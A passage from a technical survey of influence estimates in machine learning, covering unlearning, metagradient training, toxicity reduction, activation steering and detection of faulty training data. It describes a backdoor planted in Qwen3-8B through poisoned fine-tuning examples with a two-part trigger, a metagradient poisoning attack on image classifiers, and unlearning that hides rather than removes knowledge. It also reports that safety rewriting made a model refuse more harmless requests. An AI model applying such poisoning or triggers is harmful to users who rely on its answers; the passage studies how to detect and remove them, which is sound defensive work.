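| 3 | −1.72 | 2.03 |

Both methods give the same first round because the gradients of all four numbers cancel out at the original mean. After that, repeated subtraction overshoots. The loss on the 10 rises from 18 to 28, 44 and 69, passing the retrained model's loss of 32, and nothing in the calculation shows that it should stop there. Following the gradient of the remaining data stops at the right answer because that gradient shrinks to zero there.

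This self-stopping version is of little use for a large neural network. The network usually fits the remaining data well already, so the gradient on that data is small from the start and the predictions on the forget set barely change.

### A smaller calculation for linearised models

The dual representation from Sun and Valaee can speed up direct edits to a linearised network, which is a linear approximation of the original network around some starting parameters. If training penalises moving away from those parameters, the trained parameters equal the starting ones plus a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples. The calculation can therefore solve for one weight for each output on each training example, instead of one change for each parameter.

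Removing an example sets its weights to zero, so removing more examples leaves fewer weights to find. One test used a linearised network with about 2.9 million parameters, trained on 2,000 handwritten digits. Each digit had one weight for each of the ten outputs, or 20,000 in total, and removing 90% of the data left 2,000 to find.

Sun and Valaee removed 10% to 90% of the data from this network and from a linearised image network. The dual calculation was generally faster than the original, and both came close to the retrained model's parameters and to its accuracy on the removed data. For the image network, this agreement was guaranteed apart from numerical error, because the loss was quadratic and the calculation used the curvature of the remaining data, which makes it an exact Newton step.

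The timings also exclude the time needed to build a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. That matrix has 400 million entries for the digit network, but a million examples with ten outputs would require 100 trillion.

In an ordinary network, a stronger penalty made the edited models match the retrained ones more closely but lowered test accuracy.

### Why stopping when the behaviour disappears is not enough

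A common stopping rule is to edit until the model no longer shows the unwanted behaviour, but a model retrained without the forget set might still show it. Suppose a classifier recognises every picture in the forget set, and a retrained one would recognise 70% of them because it has seen similar pictures. An edit that reduces recognition to 0% leaves the classifier further from the retrained one than it was before the edit. The edit may also reveal which pictures were deleted, because the classifier now does unusually badly on them.

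Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, combined with ordinary training on the remaining data to protect accuracy. The loss on each forgotten example should rise only to the value it would have after retraining without the forget set, but the developer doesn't know that value, and it differs between examples. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the missing targets problem. The model should also do worse on some retained examples, because similar examples in the forget set had improved its performance on them.

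One test of this used SCRUB, a leading method of this kind, on an image classifier. Different forgotten images came closest to the values they would have in a retrained model at different times, and many then overshot, so no single stopping point was right for all of them.

### Fine-tuning towards predicted outputs

Georgiev and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the missing targets. Their method, datamodel matching, predicts each output with a datamodel, a linear rule whose coefficients serve as influence estimates. The procedure is:

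1. Train many models on random halves of the data, and use their outputs to fit the coefficients for each input of interest.
2. For each input, subtract the coefficients of the forgotten examples from the current model's output. The result is the target.
3. Fine-tune the model on the forget set and a sample of the retained data until its outputs match the targets.

For example, suppose the model's score for the correct label of a picture in the forget set is 5. The picture itself contributes 2 to this score, and nine similar pictures in that set contribute 0.1 each. The target is 5 − 2 − 0.9 = 2.1, so fine-tuning lowers the score to 2.1 and stops there, even if the model still recognises the picture.

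This method finds suitable parameters by fine-tuning, whereas a direct edit has to predict how each parameter should change. Flat directions in the loss therefore can't produce a huge update.

The researchers first tested fine-tuning on its own, using targets from real retrained models. Fine-tuning the model to match them took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, whereas partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. A sample of about 4% of the data was enough to guide the model on the other retained images. Predicted targets worked nearly as well as real ones.

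The predictions must include the effects of forgotten examples on one another, because leaving these out made the predictions clearly worse for sets of similar images. The effect of each example on itself was enough for random forget sets, whose images are mostly unrelated. Tests that remove only random examples are therefore too easy, since real deletion requests often concern related data, such as one person's photographs.

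### Comparing the edited model with many retrained models

Because of seed noise, a single retrained model is a poor standard. Georgiev and colleagues trained 100 models without the forget set and applied each unlearning method to another 100 trained on all the data. For each input, they recorded the margin from every model and sorted the two sets of margins into histograms. Their measure, KLoM, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the histograms:

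KLoM = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the share of retrained models in a bin, q is the share of unlearned models in the same bin, and the sum runs over all 20 bins. The result is zero when the histograms match and can't exceed about 12. Unlike a comparison of averages, KLoM also detects differences in spread.

The researchers calculated KLoM separately for forgotten, retained and new images. All three matter because a method can succeed on the forgotten images by damaging the model's performance on the others. An earlier test, U-LiRA, misses this damage. It measures whether an attacker can tell forgotten examples from ones the model never saw, so a model that gives the same output for every input passes. Gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect U-LiRA result simply by reducing the model's accuracy on new images by 20%.

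Datamodel matching came close to full retraining, as measured by KLoM, on both CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The earlier gradient-based methods often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models after unlearning three of the nine forget sets.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | Training on retained data | SCRUB | Datamodel matching | Full retraining |
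|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random images | 88.48% | 88.49% | 88.36% | 89.70% | 88.51% |
| 100 similar images | 88.07% | 88.48% | 81.99% | 89.86% | 88.51% |
| 500 images in two related groups | 10.92% | 88.48% | 85.36% | 89.89% | 88.46% |

Accuracy can reveal damage, as when gradient ascent reduced it to roughly chance level in the last row, but it can't show that a model has forgotten anything. Further training on the retained data gave almost the same accuracy as full retraining but left predictions on the forget set largely unchanged.

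Datamodel matching also does not exactly reproduce the results of retraining. Its models were more than one percentage point more accurate than the retrained ones, which a developer might welcome, and their margins differed noticeably on some retained images. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning reverses some of the original overfitting.

### How much computation it saves

The reported savings leave out the computation needed to fit the datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on half the data each, which takes about as much computation as 10,000 full training runs. They exclude this because the same datamodels can serve many requests. They also found that 1,000 models, or about 500 full runs, are enough for effective unlearning. If each request then takes 5% of a full run, the method uses less computation in total than retraining for every request only after about 526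 requests.

Estimating the coefficients with TRAK takes about a thousandth of the computation, which would bring the break-even point down to about 11 requests. The results were worse than with fitted datamodels but better than with the earlier methods. The researchers tested only one request at a time, and note that the datamodels might need recalibrating after many edits. Applying the method to language models would also take much more computation, because it needs a prediction for every possible output.

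As with the backdoor repair, influence-based edits also need to be compared with ordinary fine-tuning that uses the same total computation, including preparation. Rubinstein and Hopkins compare rescaled influence functions only with other estimates, and Sun and Valaee compare the dual representation with the original influence function and random changes to the parameters, so neither comparison shows that an influence-based edit is worth choosing over fine-tuning.

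Georgiev and colleagues explain when fine-tuning is likely to be slow. They removed five examples from a linear model with 100 examples and 400 parameters. Less than 0.01% of the required change was in directions the remaining examples could influence. Training on those examples moved the model in the other directions only through the penalty on large parameters, so it was much slower than matching the outputs of a retrained model. With a penalty 100 times stronger, training on all the remaining examples at once was slightly faster than matching the outputs.

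### Testing whether the information is still recoverable

A language model can fail to answer a direct question about deleted data but give the answer when someone asks differently. Unlearning tests therefore need to include attempts to recover the information. Microsoft Research examined this problem in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026). The paper behind it, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), used a language model with 3 billion parameters that had learned facts about 200 invented authors.

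The researchers applied six unlearning methods to make models forget facts about two authors, then tried to recover those facts after using the four methods that had done best on standard tests. Three of those four scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting. Using other questions and misleading instructions, the researchers still counted 73% to 84% of their attempts to recover the facts as successful, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

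None of the six methods used influence estimates. Two changed only the prompt, and the other four trained the model to avoid the forgotten answers or disrupted its internal representations of them. The study is therefore evidence against relying on standard forgetting tests, but not against influence-based unlearning. This omission isn't unusual, since *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts twelve recent methods for language models into three families, none of which is based on influence estimates.

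The recovery rates are also hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues give none for a model trained without data on the two authors, although the standard forgetting measure already compares each method with such a model. One successful attempt recovered Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model that had never seen the data might guess from his name. The automatic scoring was also imperfect. A human who checked ten answers disagreed with the scoring on three, including two wrong answers that had been counted as leaks.

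Some recovery techniques would fail this control completely. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one type of attack, which optimises the model's numerical input instead of its wording, can make a model produce any information, so a successful attack is no evidence of what the model remembers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that tests add as little information to the model as possible.

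Other evidence suggests that unlearning methods can hide knowledge without removing it. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic researchers found this with most of the methods they tested. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes hidden knowledge from forgotten knowledge.

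Even a perfect imitation of retraining might leave the information recoverable. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may still hold a supposedly forgotten fact implicitly, through related information. If a company deletes a page giving someone's address but keeps others that name the street and describe the house, a retrained model might still work out the address. Influence estimates predict the effect of removing particular examples, so they suit requests to delete data. To make a fact unavailable, the developer must also find every other example that supports it, or block the answer separately.

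## Can influence estimates improve the training process or steer a model?

Researchers also use influence estimates to adjust training settings such as the learning rate, to change what a model learns from particular words, and to steer a finished model while it runs. Unlearning aims to match a retrained model, whereas these uses aim to improve behaviour, so they need different evidence. A convincing gain should appear on measures that were not used to compute the scores, and should leave the model's other abilities intact. As with unlearning, it should also hold across several seeds and beat simpler methods that use the same total compute.

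### Differentiating through training

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's behaviour with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight of an example or the learning rate at a given step. Unrolled estimators such as MAGIC calculate this derivative to predict the effect of changing the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use it to improve the choices themselves, by repeating four steps:

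1. Train a model with the current settings.
2. Measure its loss on a set of target examples.
3. Work backwards through training to find how a small change in each setting would have changed that loss.
4. Adjust the settings to lower the loss, then train again from the start.

Suppose the one-parameter model for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 starts at θ = 0 and takes two training steps with a learning rate of 0.5. θ moves to 2 and then to 3. If the target is a new data point, 5, the final loss is 2. The table works backwards from this loss.

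| Training step | θ before the step | Slope of target loss after the step | Effect of extra weight on the 10 | Effect of a higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 | −2 | −2 × 4 = −8 | −2 × 2 = −4 |
| First | 0 | −1 | −1 × 5 = −5 | −1 × 4 = −4 |

In the second step, extra weight on the 10 moves θ by 4 per unit of weight, which lowers the loss at a rate of 8. In the first step, the rate is only 5, because the second step halves any earlier change in θ. Adding the two effects gives a metagradient of −13 for the weight of the 10. An extra weight of 0.02 should therefore lower the loss from 2 to 1.74, and retraining gives 1.75. The same backward pass shows that a higher learning rate would help in either step. An inverse-Hessian estimate can't show this, because the learning rate doesn't appear in the training loss.

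Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, avoids storing every intermediate state. It divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and reruns a segment when the backward pass reaches it, dividing it again in the same way. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, it keeps about 40 states in memory and runs the training five times in total. The backward pass adds more computation, since differentiating a gradient step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

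Metagradient descent needs the same smooth training that MAGIC does. To find suitable training recipes, the researchers train three models, moving the settings a little further in one random direction each time, and check whether each parameter keeps moving the same way. Wider networks, smaller final outputs and a different placement of the normalisation layers all made image classifiers smoother by this measure, but slightly reduced their accuracy.

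### What metagradient descent achieved

The clearest result is an attack in which Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images to make a classifier as inaccurate as possible. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. They trained a new model from a random start at every step and did not use the test images in the optimisation. The altered images also reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard training recipe that had not been smoothed. An effect this large can't be seed noise, so metagradients can clearly find changes to training data that affect accuracy.

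The evidence that influence estimates can improve a model is weaker. In one experiment, the researchers started from a constant learning rate and adjusted it at several points in training. After 50 rounds of adjustment, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 standard schedules on held-out images, averaged over five new seeds. If each round takes three to five times as much compute as a training run, as MAGIC does, the search used the equivalent of 150 to 250 runs. A fair comparison would be an ordinary search of that size, which might do just as well. The researchers advise against using the method for a handful of well-studied settings, and note that a grid search can run on many machines at once, while metagradient rounds must run one after another.

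They also used metagradients to select data, both for pretraining and for fine-tuning Gemma-2B. For fine-tuning, the method chose how many times to repeat each of 270,679 examples. Accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7%, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 41.2% to 42.5%. The gradient-based method LESS reached 35.2% on BBH and 41.8% on MMLU. These gains are no larger than the 1.5 points by which random selections differed in one of DATE-LM's fine-tuning tests, and the accuracies have no error bars. The method optimised each selection for examples from the same task as the test, and it showed signs of overfitting to them.

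Later research applies metagradients to data that doesn't exist yet. *GUILD* (2026) uses them to guide the collection of demonstrations for training robots. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses them as rewards for a language model that writes training texts. The generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training on the paraphrases put a readable QR code in the output weights of GPT-2, a small language model.

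This task is a good test of the calculation because ordinary text is very unlikely to produce a QR code by accident. Thrush and colleagues also varied the optimiser inside the calculation. Metagradients through Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, worked well, but metagradients through plain gradient descent failed, even after the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. With a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient is just a gradient dot product, so the failure suggests that the dot product leaves out something important about how these models learn. The number of steps had a less consistent effect. For a simpler pattern, only a generator trained with 96-step metagradients produced a perfect result, and only on the second attempt.

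### Filtering experience during reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Each attempt changes the model's parameters and therefore its later attempts. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that estimates the influence of each record within one round of training, so the developer can discard harmful records before the update. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies similar filtering to language models and reports more efficient training than the standard algorithm, PPO.

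A record that looks harmful in one training round can be useful later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found this in a simulated moon landing, where records of the lander steadying itself seemed harmful at first but improved its later behaviour. Their estimator follows each record's effect through later updates and the attempts the changed model makes. In retraining tests on two simulated robots, its linear datamodelling scores were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

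Leaving out the effect on later attempts makes the method much simpler and barely changed these scores, but the tests covered only two consecutive rounds. Small changes in what the model tries could build up over a long run. Liu and colleagues report that filtering with the simpler version improved training speed and final performance over PPO and single-round filtering. The scores are still low, so the filter probably works by removing many slightly harmful records rather than by judging any one accurately.

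### Penalising the words that teach toxicity

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) change the training loss for individual tokens. They first tried removing the passages with the most influence on toxic output and retraining. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half of it reduced toxicity by a third but made the model much worse at predicting text.

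They traced part of the problem to harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", which are common in high-scoring passages. IF-Guide therefore compares toxic queries with harmless ones. If g_tox and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and harmless continuations, the score of a token t is

score of t = −(g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t, θ₀)

A high score means extra weight on the token would make toxic continuations more likely relative to harmless ones. The method takes tokens from the top 1% of scores, starting with the passages where they are most concentrated, and adds one neighbouring token on each side. It stops when it has selected 2% of the training data.

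The new training loss reverses the sign for the selected tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

With λ = 0, the model ignores the selected tokens. With λ = 1, it learns to make them less likely in the contexts where they appear.

Coalson and colleagues trained models on a billion tokens of web text and compared IF-Guide with four baselines. Two of these filter the training data, one with a list of banned words and the other with a toxicity classifier. The other two are DPO, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and RAD, which uses a second model to steer the choice of each word during generation. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The toxicity columns show the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary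 text, and the last column is accuracy at predicting the final word of a story passage.

| Method | Toxic, main classifier | Toxic, second classifier | Perplexity | Final-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word filter | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 13.8% | 27.8% | – | 52.2% |
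| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.22 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide and RAD | 2.0% | 17.1% | – | 47.4% |

IF-Guide reduced the rate of toxic continuations ninefold, as measured by the main classifier. This measure isn't independent, because the same classifier was used to select the toxic queries that define the influence scores. The second classifier, which detects subtler toxicity and wasn't used in the scoring, measured a 2.4-fold reduction. That is still the best result for any single method, though only slightly better than RAD's. RAD did better than IF-Guide on two other sets of prompts, as measured by the main classifier.

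IF-Guide also reduced Pythia-1B's language ability, leaving it with worse perplexity and accuracy than an untreated model less than half its size, which had a perplexity of 20.80 and an accuracy of 47.6%. The loss was much smaller when IF-Guide was applied during further training of an existing model. Perplexity then rose by at most 0.5%, while toxic continuations became 3.9 to 8.3 times rarer.

The experiments only partly separate the benefit of the influence scores from that of the penalty. With λ = 0, a model with 410 million parameters produced toxic continuations for 26% of prompts, compared with 33% after toxicity filtering, so the scores seem to help in choosing tokens. Raising λ to 1 lowered the figure to 9%. The natural control would apply the same penalty to tokens chosen by a word list or a toxicity classifier, but none of the baselines does this.

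The method is also sensitive to its settings. The figure was 43% without neighbouring tokens, 9% with one on each side and 45% with two. Such large swings make it important to repeat the training with several seeds, but the main results are single values without error bars.

Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one high-end processor. A 160-million-parameter model using faster arithmetic took 7.5 hours and gave similar results. Developers can reuse the selected tokens to train other models, which spreads the compute used for scoring over several runs.

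### Rewriting the influential examples

If deleting influential data does little but penalising it does a lot, influence scores may be more useful for deciding where to intervene than for predicting the effect of removal. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They looked for the fine-tuning examples with the most influence on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer), then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

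Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting 2.5% of the examples consistently shifted the rate of abstention in the intended direction, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples. The evaluation questions were separate from those used for scoring, and every run used the same data order.

A second test shows that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, so other abilities need checking. Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers in selected training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its safety score on one set of harmful prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.80 when they rewrote random examples. But its score on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25, compared with 0.50 for the random control.

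These results support using influence scores to choose examples, but they don't validate the scores as predictions. The scores are meant to predict what happens when a training example's weight changes, and the interventions that failed made that kind of change.

### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering alters a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, without changing its training or parameters. A researcher collects texts that express a concept and texts that don't, then calculates how to shift activations from one group towards the other. Most methods count every text equally, so a weak example of the concept affects the shift as much as a strong one.

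Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, give more weight to the texts with the most influence on a concept. They define the concept with short prompts that each have two endings, one that expresses it and one that doesn't, and measure the model's preference for the first. They use EK-FAC to score each text separately for every layer, standardise the scores, and turn them into weights proportional to e^(score/τ). As τ rises, the weights go from being concentrated on a few texts to being nearly equal.

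Suppose three texts have standardised scores of 1, 0 and −1, and their values for one activation are 8, 4 and 3. Equal weighting gives a target of 5. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the target becomes 6.6. To suppress a concept such as toxicity, the method weights the toxic texts and steers the model away from them.

The curvature term is meant to favour texts that are specific to the concept. The damped inverse Hessian divides the gradient in each direction by σ + λ, where σ is the curvature in that direction and λ is the damping term. Curvature is high where a small change in the parameters changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, which Dixon and colleagues represent with 100 extracts from Wikipedia. Suppose the concept depends equally on two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1. A text with a gradient of 3 in the first direction scores 3/10.1,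 or about 0.3, while a text with a gradient of 1 in the second scores 1/0.2 = 5. A gradient dot product would rank the first text higher.

This discount applies to changes in parameters, but steering changes activations. A text can therefore get a high weight because it affects the parameters narrowly, and still produce a shift in activations that disturbs the model broadly.

Dixon and colleagues added influence weights to two existing methods. AcT calculates the shift for each layer in turn, while LinEAS learns the shifts for all layers together. The table shows their results for reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The toxicity columns give the share of generated texts that another language model judged toxic.

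| Method | Gemma: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.4% | 32.3 | 55.0% | 26.8% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
| AcT | 8.3% | 32.4 | 52.4% | 25.7% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
| AcT with influence weights | 3.1% | 51.6 | 43.8% | 17.7% | 34.7 | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 32.4 | 52.0% | 10.1% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| LinEAS with influence weights | 1.8% | 34.6 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 25.1 | 55.4% |

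Influence weighting clearly helped LinEAS here, with little or no loss of ability. With AcT, it lowered toxicity, but Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The advantage for LinEAS was smaller on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, where influence weighting reduced toxic continuations from 4.1% to 3.4% for Gemma and from 4.7% to 3.9% for Llama. With so few toxic continuations, differences of seven or eight prompts could easily be due to chance.

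The results were mixed for other concepts. When the researchers steered the models towards mentioning objects such as balloons and churches, influence weighting raised LinEAS's success rate on Llama from 29% to 42%, but also more than tripled perplexity. With weighted AcT, Llama stopped producing coherent text and mentioned the objects no more often than without steering. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true answers to common misconceptions, influence weighting raised the probability Gemma assigned to true answers from 40% to 48% with AcT, but made almost no difference with LinEAS.

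A simpler explanation for some of the gains is that influence weighting steers the model more strongly. In the three-text example, it moved the target from 5 to 6.6, and a larger unweighted shift could have done the same. A fair test would adjust the strength of each method until perplexity or MMLU accuracy was equal, then compare toxicity. Dixon and colleagues leave this test to future work.

They also compared influence scores with a simpler score based only on activations, which needs no gradients or Hessian. The two rankings of texts had a correlation of only 0.32, so the scores contain different information. But the researchers didn't steer a model with the simpler scores, so their results don't show that the extra information improves steering.

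## Can influence estimates find harmful or mislabelled training examples?

The simplest form of dataset curation is to find the bad examples and take them out, which involves four steps:

1. Choose queries and a behaviour measure. The queries can show a trusted behaviour, such as correct answers for images with verified labels, or an unwanted one, such as insults.
2. Score every training example by its estimated effect on that behaviour.
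3. Inspect or remove the examples that most damage the trusted behaviour, or most support the unwanted one.
4. Retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained without the same number of random examples.

A researcher who planted the faults can also score the ranking itself, usually by its average precision. The researcher goes down the list, notes at each faulty example what share of the examples up to and including it are faulty, and averages those shares. If the two faulty examples in a list of five come first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random order scores roughly the proportion of faults in the data, so a score of 0.2 is no better than chance when 20% of the labels are wrong but well above chance when 1% are.

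An influence method must do more than score well at finding planted faults. Removing the examples it flags and retraining must also change the model's behaviour, and the method must not flag harmless examples that resemble faulty ones. It should also outperform methods that need less compute, such as asking a language model to read each example or training a probe (a simple classifier that uses a model's activations).

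### Mislabelled images

Li and colleagues specify an influence question in three parts, one of which is the behaviour measure. They tested how much the choice of measure affects finding wrong labels. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs after randomly mislabelling a fifth of them, and used another 5,000 correctly labelled photographs to define the trusted behaviour. The table shows averages over three seeds. "Gain" is the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the top tenth of the ranking and retraining.

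| Method | Behaviour measure | Average precision | Mislabelled share of top tenth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.198 | 20% | −1.67 |
| Feature similarity | – | 0.216 | 22% | −2.70 |
| GradSim | Loss | 0.401 | 51% | 0.62 |
| GradSim | Logit | 0.345 | 39% | −0.45 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 54% | 1.06 |
| TracIn | Logit | 0.602 | 83% | 3.20 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | 70% | 2.23 |
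| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 65% | 1.40 |
| LiSSA | Logit | 0.421 | 49% | 0.11 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | 78% | 2.21 |

Switching TracIn from the loss to the logit of the correct label raised its average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 and tripled the gain in accuracy. The same change made LiSSA worse. Feature similarity did little better than chance, as expected, because it ignores labels.

The shape of the loss may explain part of TracIn's improvement. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's logit is p − 1. The slope is −0.01 for a trusted image with p = 0.99 and −0.5 for one with p = 0.5, so one doubtful image counts as much as fifty confident ones, whereas the logit counts them all equally. But by this argument LiSSA should improve too, so it can't be the full explanation. Someone cleaning a dataset would have to try several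 behaviour measures on faults they had planted themselves.

TracIn performed best when it used the logit, at all five noise levels tested, from 5% to 40%, and on all four network designs. LiSSA was much less dependable. On MobileNetV2, a compact network, its best average precision was 0.237, compared with 0.198 for random ordering.

The gain in accuracy closely follows the share of mislabelled images among those removed. Removing the top tenth of even the best ranking left more than half of the mislabelled images in the dataset. Those 4,500 removed images included about 3,740 of the roughly 9,000 mislabelled ones.

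Removing only the top 1% lowered accuracy for every method. Li and colleagues attribute this to the instability of such a small selection, which seems an incomplete explanation. About 97% of the images in TracIn's top 1% were mislabelled when it used the logit, yet removing them still lowered accuracy by 1.57 points. Removing a random 1% also lowered accuracy more than removing a random 5% did (2.58 points against 0.83). Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, since the researchers retrained once for each seed. Differences of about a point in the table are therefore weak evidence. TracIn's figure of 3.20 is more reliable, because it is nearly five points better than random removal and varied little between seeds.

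The baselines leave out two obvious alternatives. One is to rank the images by their loss early in training, since networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. The other is to train a classifier on the 5,000 trusted images and flag every label that differs from its prediction.

### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

The behaviour measure matters even more for language models, whose responses have several parts that can go wrong separately. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 school science questions with explanations. They replaced the answer with a wrong one in 500 examples, and the explanation with one from a different question in another 500.

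Each kind of fault makes up a tenth of the data, so a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.1. The gradient-based methods found wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94 when they measured influence on the answer's logit or margin, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured influence on the explanation's loss. For finding mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better. GradSim scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin.

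The default loss, averaged over the whole response, did worse on wrong answers than on wrong explanations. If only one token in a 50-token response gives the answer, that token has a fiftieth of the weight in the average.

Multiplying feature similarity by two further signals takes little compute and worked surprisingly well here. One signal is how the training loss would change the training example's output, and the other is how the behaviour measure depends on the query's output. Average precision rose from 0.100 to 0.984 for wrong answers and from 0.102 to 0.509 for wrong explanations. Neither signal was enough alone. The result also depended on the layer, and average precision for wrong answers fell to 0.320 at the last one. For mislabelled photographs, the same method reached only 0.337.

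### A backdoor with harmless lookalikes

A second experiment on Qwen3-8B included harmless examples designed to be mistaken for poisoned ones. The backdoor required both a heading beginning "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol". The 500 poisoned examples had both, with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same note under a "Practice Set" heading, with the right answer. The remaining 4,000 had no note.

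After fine-tuning, the model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of test questions that met both conditions, and correctly answered about 94% of those that met only one. The table shows the results after the researchers removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and trained again. The last row shows the ideal case, in which exactly the poisoned examples are removed.

| Method | Behaviour measure | Average precision | Poison removed | Lookalikes removed | Attack success after retraining |
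|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.105 | 11% | 10.2% | 80.9% |
| Feature similarity | – | 0.492 | 49% | 21.2% | 56.8% |
| GradSim | Answer logit | 0.221 | 22% | 6.3% | 79.5% |
| LESS | Answer logit | 0.183 | 21% | 8.8% | 81.3% |
| TracIn | Response loss | 0.481 | 50% | 2.9% | 56.3% |
| TracIn | Answer margin | 0.782 | 75% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| TracIn | Answer logit | 0.872 | 84% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
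| Ideal removal | – | – | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |

TracIn with the answer logit did almost as well as the ideal removal, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Selecting by feature similarity removed twice as many lookalikes as selecting at random, because it detected the note but not the heading that made the note dangerous.

The ranking didn't have to be perfect to prevent the backdoor. TracIn with the answer margin left a quarter of the poisoned examples in the training data, and the retrained model still didn't learn the backdoor. Removing about half gave results that varied widely between seeds. Chance also affects the retraining check. LESS with the response loss removed no more poison than random choice, yet attack success fell to 62% on average, probably because the model didn't learn the backdoor in one of the three runs.

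The method worked only when the query contained the trigger and the measure was the logit of the attacker's answer. When the query contained the trigger but the measure was the logit of the correct answer, TracIn's average precision dropped to 0.061. This is below chance because poisoned examples push the model away from the correct answer and so rank towards the bottom of the list. When the measure was the logit of the attacker's answer but the query lacked the trigger, average precision was 0.308. A developer must therefore have observed the backdoor at least once before this procedure can trace it.

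The result also did not carry over fully to other models. Average precision was 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned a weaker backdoor (49% attack success). On Llama, feature similarity reached 0.626, and TracIn flagged 19% of the lookalikes.

### Searching for a trait

A single query is a poor description of a broad trait such as flattery. If a model's flattering reply happens to mention tax, an influence function may rank training examples about tax highly. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with a measure of the trait itself. They start from a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. The behaviour measure is how far the activations a(x, θ) at one layer point in that direction while the model processes a text x:

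f(θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ)

Kowal and colleagues keep everything else in the influence function the same, including the inverse Hessian, which they approximate with EK-FAC. The method still needs texts to measure, and for these they use the five replies from the fine-tuned model that show the trait most strongly.

Simplifying the formula gives two much cheaper scores. The first simplification replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. The second does the same to the matrix that describes how a parameter change prompted by one text affects the activations on another. That leaves vᵀ∇L, where the gradient is now taken with respect to the training example's activations. This is roughly proportional to the projection difference,

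vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y is the answer in the training data and y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, vᵀa(x, y), which amounts to running a probe over the data.

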